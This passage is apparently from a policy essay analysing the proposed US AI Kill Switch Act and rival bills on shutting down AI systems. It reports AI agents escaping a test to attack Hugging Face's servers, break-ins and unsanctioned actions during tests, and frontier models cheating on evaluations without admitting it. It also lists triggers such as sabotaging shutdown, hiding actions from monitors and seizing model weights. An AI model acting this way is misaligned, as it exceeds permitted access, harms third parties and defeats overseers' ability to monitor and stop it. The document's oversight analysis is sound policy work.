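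"Technology missing" also covers inadequate sensors, as well as the lack of an off switch. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras hadn't distinguished from a bright sky, and the driver died. No official could have ordered a stop in the seconds available, so the car needed a sensor that recognised the lorry.

Even the figure of 30 out of 35 is weak evidence about an agent that buys steel, because only six of the 30 cases involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. The data also end in May 2026, before the summer's incidents. Perez hadn't registered the breakdown by autonomy in advance, and the two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. When he rechecked 24 harder cases on which they agreed, he changed five. The study gives a good reason to doubt that legal authority alone will stop agents, but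 it doesn't show how often that authority would fail.

A law for agents therefore has to make companies build a working stop as well as let someone order its use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would do both. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would require companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

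- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) also says the bill would require the ability to slow a system down, but the bill's text would only require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider imposing that requirement. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring the ability to disable single capabilities and to move dependent services to a backup.

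The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. For the bill to apply, the company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The bill would not cover the manufacturer, but it might cover the company that supplies the model for the manufacturer's purchasing agent.

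If "such technology" in the revenue test means one particular system, a model released in March could earn billions by December and not be covered until January, because it earned nothing the year before. If it means all of a developer's large systems, revenue from older models would make the new one subject to the bill. The broader reading makes more sense, and the Secretary could settle the matter, since the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

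Stopping the model also does not affect the rest of the agent, including any orders in its queue. Perez points out that nothing in the bill covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployed system depends on.

### Who may order it

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry it out. The government would get no shutdown button and no direct access to anyone's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, by audit or on-site inspection if necessary.

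Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. If a company earns $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine would be more than 14 times its daily earnings from them. For a company that earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, it would be a fifth of daily earnings. The largest developers could therefore afford to defy an order for a while, though the Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could sue.

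Giving the job to one official avoids the main fault of Korea's law, which lets the head of any central agency request an emergency shutdown but makes none of them responsible for preparing to do so. Perez doubts that this arrangement could handle a real emergency. The American executive order on AI of June 2026 has a similar fault because it assigns security tasks to five officials without naming a lead. None of the five took part in the June withdrawal.

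Congress could still divide the power between two departments. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If both bills passed as introduced, one department could stop a running model and Commerce could stop work on its successor. The two would need to agree beforehand on who acts first if a model escapes during development.

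Perez would extend the power to companies that neither bill targets. He proposes an emergency authority to issue orders to cloud providers, model-hosting services and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. A cloud company could then cut off a runaway program even if the developer was slow to act or didn't know the program was its own. He would require each order to name the activity, state the reasons, disturb other users as little as possible and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary.

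### On what evidence

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Four kinds of event would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
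- It escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by subverting a monitor or gaining access to its own weights.

The past tense matters most for the second kind. Suppose hospitals use a covered model to check prescriptions, an update makes it miss dangerous drug combinations, and three patients die. The model is pursuing the goal its developer intended, but badly, and it has hidden nothing. The Secretary would have to wait for seven more deaths or $100 million in damage before issuing an order under this law, though health regulators might be able to act under others. The past tense is much less of an obstacle for the other three kinds because they don't require harm. For example, the Secretary could issue an order the same day a model hid a single action from its monitor.

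The bill would not have covered the dispute in June. The sponsors write that it addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face attack and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, where the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". But in June the government had evidence that people could bypass a model's safeguards, which isn't on the list unless it leads to deaths or enormous losses. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a power to act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in a scheme of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing rules about what companies should be able to do, so such a risk would not by itself trigger an order.

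Other laws set the threshold earlier. Korea's requires imminent harm, and the FRONTIER Act would require an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials who act on forecasts will sometimes be wrong, so an earlier threshold brings more needless stops. The sensible compromise is to set a higher threshold for more severe measures. Evidence of a credible risk could justify slowing a model or disabling one capability for a few days, while a complete shutdown would require an incident or imminent danger to life.

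The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. This exclusion might have covered the break-in that prompted the bill, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

| Condition in the bill | The July break-in | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The company offers the system to others and earned $500 million from such technology last year | Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released | Doubtful for the unreleased model |
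| One of the four kinds of event took place | Nobody died, but agents got past their restrictions and attacked a company that OpenAI never meant them to touch | Probably, as a loss of control |
| It was outside red-teaming or other structured testing | The agents were in a test, but Hugging Face's servers were not part of it | Disputed |
| It has occurred | The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Yes, but too late to interrupt it |

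Lawyers would probably dispute the third condition. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left their controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which need not be controlled, and the test was still under way when the agents attacked. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) presents the exclusion alongside OpenAI's statement that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation". OpenAI could cite the exclusion to argue that the bill didn't apply. The Secretary could reply that another company's production servers are outside any test.

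The Secretary has the better argument, given the exclusion's purpose. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests so that they can correct it, and they would test less if every time they succeeded they had to report it to the government and risk a shutdown. That reasoning doesn't apply once a stranger's servers are involved, but a company facing $20 million a day would contest this. Anthropic's three break-ins and the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise also happened during tests, so the exclusion could be read to cover every major incident of that summer. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that limits the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

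Even with that change, the bill would not have protected Hugging Face. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so the deadline in this case would have been 4 August. An order at that point could still have been useful, by keeping OpenAI from running the models again until it had repaired its safeguards, but that is not what the term "kill switch" suggests.

### Whose knowledge counts

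Hugging Face knew about the intrusion a week before OpenAI did. The bill gives such a victim no formal role. Only the developer must report, even though it may be the last to find out. The Secretary could listen to a victim, and the department could issue subpoenas and investigate, but the victim would have no right to a decision or even an answer.

Perez finds that under almost every instrument he surveyed, officials learn what they know about a system from the company that wants to keep it running. Under the EU's AI Act, a bank or hospital that discovers a serious incident with an AI system it uses must inform the provider first and the authorities afterwards. He would require it to tell both at once, and would require the authority to give a reasoned decision within a fixed time whenever such a user brought credible evidence. These changes would add little burden and would make use of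 people who watch the system work every day.

In the EU, a scientific panel of outside experts can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. But the panel can't demand access to the model or make anyone act on the alert.

California's developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's developers will have 72 hours to report one to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Neither law specifies what the office should do with a report or ensures that it employs anyone who can assess one. California and Connecticut also forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This protection could matter more than the reporting duty, since an employee may see the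 danger before her employer admits there is anything to report.

Companies will find it harder to supply reliable evidence as they hand more research to AI. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and might be good at obscuring evidence. It responds by setting a very high standard of evidence. Perez objects that a high standard does little against a system that can tamper with the evidence, and he would rather give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and dispute a company's findings. The FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this by having the government license independent organisations to assess developers.

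Under the bill, only the developer can dispute an order. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and the request is treated as refused if no reply comes. The developer also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The hospitals and manufacturers that depend on the model cannot appeal, although they know best how the shutdown is affecting them.

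### Abuse, mistakes and dependent services

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a power quickly against a cyber intrusion. He thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it. The July timeline supports the first claim, because the attack was over before OpenAI, let alone the government, knew about it. The second claim depends on how easily an official could find grounds for an order.

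An administration that wanted to punish a developer could probably find a qualifying incident in the logs of any large model, because three of the four kinds of incident have no minimum severity and concealing a single action from a monitor is enough. AISI reported in July that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat on its evaluations and that none reliably admitted it, according to Perez. Those cases would not count because they happened in tests, but similar behaviour surely occurs in ordinary use. The bill is therefore too broad, because it covers a model that hides something trivial, and also too narrow, because it does not cover the prescription checker until it has killed ten people.

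After that, the main restraint is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That wording doesn't cover the damage caused by stopping the system. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules on the capabilities companies should have, but not when ordering a company to use them. An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for a restart. The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX also had no end date, but the agency eventually published the corrections each aircraft needed.

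Suppose the Secretary shuts down a model by mistake. If the developer takes the full 48 hours to petition and the Secretary takes the full five days to answer, a week passes before anyone has to reconsider. The manufacturer has nine days of steel in stock and could manage that week with a few phone calls. A hospital that uses the same model to sort emergency patients could not wait that long. Perez's proposal that hospitals, banks and utilities maintain a minimum service without AI would help more than a faster appeal, because it also helps when the shutdown is right.

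Thierer also objects that companies would meet the government's standard and do no more, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". That can happen with any minimum standard, but the objection is stronger against a long list of prescribed procedures than against a duty to be able to switch a model off, because a company could do little beyond that duty except switch the model off faster.

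These objections matter less than the fact that the government can already stop a model without a stop law. In June it stopped two within hours, under a directive the public has not seen. The bill would require a finding that a defined incident had occurred, consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress on the reasons, and review by a named court. It would not repeal the export powers, so an administration could still use those when the bill's conditions were inconvenient. To reduce the danger of abuse, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to shut down a model on safety grounds, and add an expiry date, a minimum severity and a duty to weigh the damage of stopping.

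### California and Congress

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that did not become law, would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. In some circumstances, the duty would also have applied to operators of large computing clusters. Developers would have had to write down in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown.

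Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm. The objection also applies to H.R. 9917, which bases its threshold on computing spending too. It is partly valid for agents, because a cheap model with access to a company's bank account can do more harm than an expensive one with no access to anything. But the most serious incidents of 2026 involved frontier models, and a rule that covered every small developer would have been much harder to defend.

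After the veto, California shifted from stopping models to requiring reports on them. SB 53, passed in 2025, imposes no shutdown requirement. In 2026, legislators failed to pass the PAUSE Act, which would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until an employee had reviewed the exchange. The state's latest step, an executive order of 18 September 2026, can't give state agencies power to shut down a private company's model unless a statute authorizes it. Perez's survey, dated 4 October, still found no American AI law that lets anyone halt a system in operation.

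Congress may also limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects of SB 53. Trahan published an outline in November that would instead preserve stronger state protections, but she had not released bill text by the 26th, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu says he would reject any bill that prevented states from going further than the federal government.

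The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, was introduced in September, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). It would have NIST, the standards agency, write guidance on how organisations can find the agents on their own networks, check who built them, monitor them and shut them down. It creates no power to order a stop. It might still be the most useful of the federal bills for the manufacturer, because a Secretary in Washington will never hear about a problem as small as 200 boxes of bolts, but the IT manager can act on guidance about his own network.

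None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. His argument against haste applies better to limits on development than to a duty to maintain an off switch, which would cost a company with $500 million in revenue very little.

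H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would do so from a stronger position, since House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.
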